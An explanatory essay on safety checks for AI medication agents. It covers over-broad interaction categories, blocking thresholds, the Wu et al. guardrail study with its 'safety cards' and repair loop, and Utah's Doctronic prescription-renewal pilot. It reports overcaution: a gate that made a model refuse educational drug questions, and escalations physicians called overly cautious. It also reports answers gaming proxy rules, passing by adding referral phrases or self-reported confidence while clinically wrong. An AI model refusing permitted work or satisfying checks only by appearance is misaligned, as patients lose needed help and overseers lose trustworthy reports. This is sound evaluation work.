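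To measure how much this matters, *SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked for interactions and contraindications at each level among the medicines doctors had prescribed to intensive-care patients in two US databases.

| Patients with at least one flag | Fourth level | Third level |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, MIMIC-IV | 30.1% | 64.0% |
| Interaction, MIMIC-III | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Contraindication, MIMIC-IV | 0.43% | 1.06% |
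| Contraindication, MIMIC-III | 0.23% | 0.57% |

Both columns cover the same prescriptions, so the broader categories alone more than doubled the number of flagged patients. The paper argues that these categories overstate the risk, which is very likely true of most of the extra flags, since each one extends a known interaction to related drugs without evidence that they share it. The finer level doesn't measure true hazards either, because it still groups several substances together and no clinician reviewed the flags.

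The SafeRx-Agent system recommends medicines and then runs a safety filter. The filter looks up interactions and contraindications in tables, and a language model then keeps or removes each flagged drug. It might keep two drugs that the patient has taken together before without trouble. With GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-IV, the filter cut the share of patients with a flagged interaction from 53% to 28%. But the share of the doctors' own choices that the system recommended also fell, from 38% to 32%. Some of the doctors' choices that the filter removed may have been risky, but others were probably appropriate.

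### A safety gate that ran on every task

A check can also over-block when it runs on requests where nobody is about to take a medicine. In *MDIA*, the contraindication check at first ran only on writing tasks. When the developers extended it to every type of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a 50-case sample from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' conversations with AI. The model had started refusing educational questions and requests to correct misinformation because they mentioned drugs.

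The developers fixed this by limiting the gate to text that works like a prescription, such as a discharge handout or a translated medication leaflet. It no longer ran on requests such as talking points for a colleague who believes vaccines cause autism. According to the paper, the limited gate added 2.2 points on all 525 cases and 5.0 points on those designed to provoke unsafe answers.

Scores on a 50-case sample have a random error of about 7 points, according to the paper. It describes another change that appeared to gain 3.4 points on 50 cases but lost 2.5 on the full set. The 13.8-point fall is large enough that the over-refusal was probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. The 2.2-point gain is about the size of the random error on the full benchmark, so it is weak evidence that the limited gate improved the answers.

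The same mistake in a medication agent would block Joan's question about why amoxicillin might be dangerous for her. A check that runs only when the agent calls the tool to send an order avoids this, which may be one reason Hong and colleagues' hard rules did not reduce task success.

### How likely harm must be before a check should block

No check can eliminate both kinds of error, so a developer has to decide how much risk justifies a block. Let *p* be the probability that the order would harm the patient, *B* the loss from a wrong block and *M* the loss from a miss. Assume correct decisions cause no loss.

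- Blocking is a mistake only if the order is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*.
- Passing is a mistake only if the order is hazardous, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*.

Blocking is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

Block when *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as costly as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

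| A miss costs | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 times a wrong block | 16.7% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 500 times | 0.2% |

In the base-rate example, a blocked request has about a 9% chance of being hazardous, well above 2%, so blocking it is the better choice even though most of the blocks are wrong. If each wrong block counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 50, the check results in 1,140 units (990 from wrong blocks and 150 from misses), compared with 5,000 without a check. The check is worth having as long as a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrong block.

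Wrongly blocking a medicine does little harm if an equally good one is available, but a lot if the patient has a serious infection that only penicillin treats well. The harm from a missed allergy ranges from an itchy rash to a fatal collapse. A single threshold for every drug and every allergy will therefore be too strict for some orders and too lenient for others.

### What to do about Joan's hives

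Joan's entry contains only "PCN: hives, age 6". About 8% of the people tested in the English trial reacted, which is above the 2% threshold. A check that could only block or pass should therefore block her amoxicillin as a precaution, even though she is probably not allergic.

The answer depends on how harmful the reaction would be. If the likely reaction were a mild rash, only five times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold would rise to about 17% and the check should pass the order. But the people in the trial took their first dose in a hospital clinic, and Joan would take hers at home, where a severe reaction is more dangerous. She also might not have qualified for the trial. Her record doesn't show whether the hives were widespread or how soon they appeared.

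A few questions could change the estimate considerably. Clinicians use a short score called PEN-FAST, based on how long ago the reaction happened, how severe it was and whether it needed treatment. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that the score can identify a group in which fewer than 1% react to a challenge. If Joan's answers put her in that group, her estimated risk would fall below the 2% threshold. The score was worse at separating allergic from non-allergic patients in an independent Asian group, so a low score should support a clinician's decision rather than trigger an order automatically.

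Her second request is another clue. If pharmacy records show that she has collected Augmentin several times since childhood, and she confirms that she finished the courses without a reaction, she is very unlikely to be allergic to amoxicillin. A clinician could then correct the label so that the check doesn't block the same request next time.

Until then, the check should hold the order while the agent asks Joan about the reaction and any penicillin she has taken since. The agent should then send her answers and the request to a clinician. The clinician also needs to know about the warfarin, or they may replace the amoxicillin with an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin.

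### Who bears the cost of each error

The threshold does not account for who bears the harm from each error. A wrong block wastes the patient's time and may leave them with a worse antibiotic. It also adds to antibiotic resistance, which harms people who never used the service. A miss can kill the patient, but it also exposes the clinician, the hospital and the developer to blame and legal risk. The people who set the threshold therefore have a reason to block too much.

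*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* points out that wrong penicillin allergy labels are common and harmful but "invisible", while giving penicillin to someone who is truly allergic is rare and obvious. Family doctors interviewed for *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice* knew that wrong labels do harm but rarely challenged them, because they saw a risk to their patients and to their own professional standing.

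A deeper objection is that adding up harms can justify seriously injuring one patient to spare hundreds of others a delay. Many people would reject that trade, however many delays it prevented. The objection is weaker when both risks fall on the same person. Joan faces both the risk of delayed treatment and the risk of a reaction, so a clinician can explain the choice and ask what she prefers. Her preference can't settle the question of antibiotic resistance, which affects everyone else.

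The formula is still useful because a service has to state its assumptions to use it. Patients and clinicians can then argue about whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad as a wrong block, which is harder when the choice is hidden in a software setting. The service should report wrong blocks as well as misses, because wrong blocks are harder to notice.

### Warning, asking or sending the case to a clinician

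Many hazards need only a warning, if a competent person will read it and can act on it. The warning's effect depends heavily on how strongly the software presents it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compared three levels of alert at a specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital assigned different problems to each level, so alert wording and design don't explain the whole difference. The paper recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications, warnings for unsuitable doses and reminders for low-risk problems.

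Asking the patient is the easiest option when they know the missing fact, especially since the agent is already talking with them. It works badly for facts that patients often get wrong, such as whether a childhood rash was a true allergy. The agent also shouldn't keep rewording the question until it gets an answer that lets the order through.

A handoff also has a downside. Let *H* be its size, and assume for simplicity that the clinician always decides correctly. A handoff is then better than passing the order when *p* is above *H* ÷ *M*, and better than blocking it when *p* is below 1 − *H* ÷ *B*. Suppose a wrong block is five times as bad as a handoff, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block. The check should then pass orders with less than a 0.4% chance of harm, refuse those above 80%, and send the rest to a clinician. Joan's amoxicillin, at roughly 8%, is well inside the range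 for a handoff.

As the queue of handoffs grows, clinicians have less time for each case. In the base-rate example, replacing every block with a handoff would give them 1,087 cases to review, of which 990 would be safe. Removing avoidable false alarms first, by using narrower drug categories and correcting old labels, leaves clinicians more time for the cases that need judgement.

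## Clinician review and automatic action after the check

The fourth premise in the argument for checking first is that whatever happens after a pass or a block is safe. A pass can send an order straight to the pharmacy, while a block can lead to clinician review, a refusal or another attempt by the agent. If the check correctly stops Joan's amoxicillin on a Friday night and the agent tells her only to see a doctor, she still has an untreated chest infection.

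Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, measured how much this step matters. They ran the same guardrail on five language models, first with a safe message replacing every failed answer and then without one.

### Five gates and a safety card

The guardrail inspects the model's answer before the user receives it. With each answer, the model has to fill in a "safety card", a short form for the software to read. The card states what kind of answer it is, how confident the model is, what information is missing and which patient's record the model used. The guardrail has 15 hard rules. One limits the number of repair attempts, and the other 14 belong to five gates that run in a fixed order:

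1. The **schema gate** tests whether the card is complete and in the right format.
2. The **authority gate** keeps the model within its role. For example, patients may not receive a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, and an answer labelled as general education may not contain a specific dose.
3. The **completeness gate** stops a treatment recommendation if the card lists missing information, and requires a referral for most kinds of answer when confidence is low.
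4. The **tool gate** compares the patient number in each tool call with the number for the session. It also requires at least one source, retrieved with a tool, behind any treatment recommendation.
5. The **metamorphic gate** compares answers to two versions of a case. For example, the model should not become more specific when the researchers remove facts.

A wrong patient number blocks the answer at once. For most other violations, the software attempts a repair: it sends the model a list of the rules it broke and prompts it for a new answer. After two failed repairs, the software escalates the case.

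None of the 15 rules compares a drug with an allergy.

### Violations with and without a fallback

Wu and colleagues used two sets of 200 scenarios. One was synthetic and covered eight kinds of harm equally, including missed emergencies and medication errors. The other came from hospital records in the MIMIC database.

With "handoff on", the software replaced every blocked or escalated answer with a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider." With "handoff off", the user received the original answer even though it had failed the check. The table gives results for the synthetic set.

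| Model | Violations with no guardrail | Violations reaching the user, handoff on | Violations reaching the user, handoff off | Answers delivered, handoff on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 79.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |

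With handoff on, the paper reports a maximum rate of 6%, and no rate in its main results is above 4%. With handoff off, it reports a range of 0 to 50%. The upper end comes from Qwen with extra prompts to guide its repairs. Qwen's rate was 79.5% without those prompts and 82% with no repairs at all.

Violation rates are low with handoff turned on largely because of the design, much like Hong and colleagues' 0%. The rules that define a violation also trigger the replacement message, so few violations can remain.

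The rates with handoff off also need careful interpretation. Qwen's rate was higher with the guardrail than without it, even when the guardrail made no repairs and so could not have changed the answers. For Qwen, Llama and Meditron, the handoff-off rates are identical to those from a stricter measure that counts every blocked or escalated answer as a violation, although some of those answers may have been acceptable.

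Wu and colleagues describe the condition with handoff turned off as an engineering test, not a model of real autonomous use. A medication agent working alone could fail closed and send nothing, which would prevent the violation but leave the patient without the medicine.

### Why repair separates the models

In the synthetic set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 21 of the 22 answers that the guardrail sent back. Gemma repaired 21 of 24, Meditron 21 of 48 and Qwen 5 of 103.

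Qwen's main problem was that it often produced safety cards the software couldn't read, and a repair needs a readable card. Claude's cards were always valid, so the software could identify exactly what Claude needed to fix, such as a treatment recommended without retrieving a source.

Llama 8B is an exception to the paper's conclusion that the models' success at repair matches their ranking with handoff turned off. It repaired 21 of 22 answers, as many as Claude, yet 34.5% of its answers reached the user with a violation. The guardrail had blocked 69 of its 200 answers outright, which is also 34.5%, and a blocked answer gets no repair. Only a wrong patient number causes an outright block, so Llama seems to have failed mostly by entering the wrong number. Software could fill in the patient number from the login session.

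The handoff rate depends on how often a model breaks a rule, whether that rule allows a second attempt, and how well the model repairs its answers.

A successful repair means only that the new answer passes the rules. One rule requires a referral to urge the patient to seek care, and the software checks for any of 14 phrases, so the model can pass by adding one. This improves a referral that lacked such wording, but a repair can't fix an error that no rule tests for.

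### What the low rates cost

With handoff on, the guardrail withheld 157 of Qwen's 200 answers in the synthetic set and one of Claude's. At these rates, a clinic with 1,000 questions a day would have about 785 cases to review with Qwen and 5 with Claude. Both models would look similarly safe in a report that counted only the violations that reached the user.

With the extra repair prompts, users received 51.5% of Qwen's answers, up from 21.5%. The paper recommends these prompts for every model, but results were slightly worse for some, including Claude, whose share of delivered answers fell from 98.5% to 95% on the scenarios from hospital records.

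Wu and colleagues suggest that a service can tolerate escalating 20 to 30% of its cases if it has the staff to handle them. Their experiment can't test this because no clinician received the withheld cases. The "handoff" was a message to the user, which in practice is a refusal. The study therefore has no data on how long patients would wait or how often the clinician would decide correctly.

### Answers from three hospitals

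The researchers then ran more cases through two sizes of Llama 3.1. They built 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at Emory University Hospital, Grady Memorial Hospital and the University of Colorado Hospital.

Without the guardrail, 24.9% of the answers from the 70-billion-parameter model broke a rule. With the guardrail and handoff on, no violations reached the user, and the guardrail delivered 98% of the answers. With handoff off, the violation rate was 2.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model also had no violations with handoff on, but the guardrail delivered only about 36% of its answers.

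The larger model's result was close to perfect by the paper's main measure. It held when the researchers removed important clinical facts from the scenarios, and when they added text in which a clinician pressed the model to ignore the rules.

### Obeying the rules and being clinically right

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the larger model's final outputs without knowing the guardrail's verdicts. The guardrail had allowed 30 and intercepted 20.

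| Guardrail's verdict | Outputs reviewed | Potentially harmful | Missing critical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Allowed | 30 | 5 | not given here |

All five harmful outputs had passed every rule, and two of them were at the highest severity level, "catastrophic". The errors included a misread lab result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

Five of 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 34%. If the same share held for the roughly 2,880 answers the guardrail allowed, about 480 would be potentially harmful, with an interval of about 210 to 970. Even 210 would be hard to reconcile with a violation rate of 0.0% if readers take that rate as a measure of patient safety.

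The review is small, and a second physician might have judged some answers differently. It covers only one model, and newer models may make fewer clinical errors. But the physician had no reason to favour either verdict, and in no other part of the study did a clinician judge what the user would have read.

The 20 intercepted outputs are harder to interpret. The physician saw the replacement message, not the model's original answer, so the review can't show whether the guardrail had stopped a dangerous answer or a useful one. A message to consult a provider isn't harmful in itself, but it gives no clinical information. In an emergency, a patient needs to know how urgently to get help. Joan would need to know that the check had stopped her antibiotic because of her penicillin entry, and who would contact her about an alternative.

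An answer can obey all 15 rules and still be wrong because most of the rules test the safety card or the wording. Suppose a doctor asks the model how to treat Joan's chest infection, and it recommends amoxicillin. The card correctly labels the answer as a treatment recommendation and lists high confidence, no missing information, the right patient number and one retrieved source, a pneumonia guideline. The answer passes every rule. But the model itself fills in the entries for confidence and missing information, so a model that overlooks Joan's allergy will probably also report that nothing is missing. The rules that test these entries are proxy rules, like the Cedar rule that tests whether somebody mentioned allergies.

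A model's violation rate can also rise when its clinical reasoning hasn't changed. After Wu and colleagues trained Llama 8B on 1,920 examples of safe answers, its unsupervised violation rate on MedAgentBench rose from 12.7% to 51.0%. According to the paper, the training disrupted the format of the model's safety cards but left its clinical reasoning intact. Adding 400 examples of correct formatting lowered the rate to 4.7%.

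A rule that compared drugs with allergies might have caught the unsuitable drug, depending on why the drug was unsuitable, but it would not have caught the misread lab result or the neurological emergency.

### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, the service mentioned at the start. According to Nonalgorithmic's newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the price is $4 and about 190 medicines are eligible.

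The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the renewal procedure. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The agreement lists an interaction check and an allergy check but doesn't specify whether program code or a language model makes the comparison.

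Renewals are easier than new prescriptions because the patient has usually taken the drug already, so an unknown allergy to it is less likely. The main hazards are changes since the last prescription, such as a new medicine, a pregnancy or failing kidneys. The service doesn't renew short courses of antibiotics, so Joan could not use it for her amoxicillin.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

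| Phase | Who it covers | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the order goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the order has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Later descriptions differ. According to Nonalgorithmic, the thresholds of 250 and 1,000 requests apply to each group of medicines separately, which would keep physicians involved for much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Reviewing a tenth of the renewals is very different from reviewing all of them when the AI's errors are still unknown.

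### Where the 97% agreement comes from

Doctronic's most prominent figure is 97% agreement between its AI and physicians. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one physician to 97%.

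This method can only raise the agreement rate, because a second physician can approve a renewal that the first one questioned, but nobody rechecks the renewals that the first one approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic.

The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious.

At these percentages, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. If all the escalations were clinical, physicians would agree with about 193 of them. Both physicians would object to about 22 of the renewals, so the AI would have escalated 193 of the 215 cases that needed a physician, or 90%. If an objection from the first physician is enough, the number of renewals that needed a physician rises to 65, and the share of cases escalated falls to 75%. Neither percentage measures the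 AI's sensitivity to hazards, because a physician who asks for a lab result hasn't found that the drug is dangerous.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained more recent data and published it with the public radio station KUER in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This doesn't match the 72% from the first five months, probably because the two figures count different things. Some patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that isn't on the list or given up partway. Without the reasons for each case, the low completion rate isn't enough to show over-blocking.

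Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI about safety in 13 renewals. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. If the 13 were among them, the disagreement rate was at least 2.2%.

### What the pilot can't show about missed hazards

Suppose Joan's doctor has replaced her warfarin with apixaban, another blood thinner, which is on Doctronic's list. Her aspirin isn't in the pharmacy database, and she forgets to mention it to the AI. The AI recommends renewing the apixaban. A physician reads the information the AI gathered, finds nothing wrong and approves the renewal. The pilot counts this as agreement, although both the AI and the physician have missed the hazard of taking aspirin with apixaban.

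Agreement rates can show when the AI misjudges the facts it has, but not when it failed to collect a fact, unless the physician notices the gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts doesn't reliably contain lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergy entries or notes that a doctor has stopped a drug, all of which can be in a patient's full medical record.

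The company also reports no adverse events. During Phase One, a physician approved every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so this result reflects the AI and the physician together. The review may have prevented harm in the 13 disputed renewals. Under Phase Three, a sample of 5 to 10% would include about one of those 13 on average, and its order would already have gone out.

The number of renewals is also small. By the rule of three, no adverse events in 600 renewals would still be consistent with a true rate of one in 200. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harms "of which Participant becomes aware". If Joan went to hospital with a bleeding stomach two months after her renewal, the hospital might never connect the two or tell Doctronic.

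The data are better at revealing excessive caution, because every escalation goes to a physician who can call it unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of these cases, which could help many patients. But the data record few missed hazards, so if the company relies on them to loosen the AI's threshold, it won't know how many more hazards get through.

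Reviewers could find those hazards only with information that the AI didn't have, such as answers from phone calls to a random sample of patients. The state has started its own review, but Nonalgorithmic describes it as the work of 10 volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor. If the volunteers read only the AI's transcripts, they will miss the same hazards as Doctronic's physicians.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

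On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was live. In their letter, they argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a March meeting that he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

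The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the AI had to show consistent safety before the next phase. This is a good answer for Phase One, but it doesn't address the objection to later phases, when the review that made the pilot safe will come after the order or not at all. The American College of Physicians objected to an AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time of approval.

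In a May memo, Utah considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. The memo's best argument is that a strict requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Going without medicine is also dangerous. The memo cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year, though easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths.

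The memo also argues that other prescribers often lack full records. For example, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know their history. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

According to the memo, full records would also add little because the list of medicines already leaves out drugs that need routine lab tests. This argument is weaker, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. It also includes chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and patients on it would be required to have a blood test under the memo's own proposal.

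The memo's proposals for riskier drugs are more convincing. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Before each refill of apixaban, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, planned operations and any recent start of aspirin or similar painkillers. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. This would catch many patients in Joan's position, but perhaps not Joan, because she has taken aspirin for years. The question about painkillers should cover current use as well as recent changes.

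### Responsibility and the FDA

When a physician renews a drug by mistake, the patient knows who made the decision. According to the state's memo, Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Liability matters for safety as well as fairness, because a company that pays for the harm it causes has a stronger reason to look for missed hazards.

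Federal law also distinguishes between software that advises a clinician and software that acts alone. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on decision-support software. An AI that sends prescription renewals to a pharmacy with no clinician involved doesn't qualify for the exemption.

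The FDA may never review the software, even if it falls outside the exemption. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the agency's permission.
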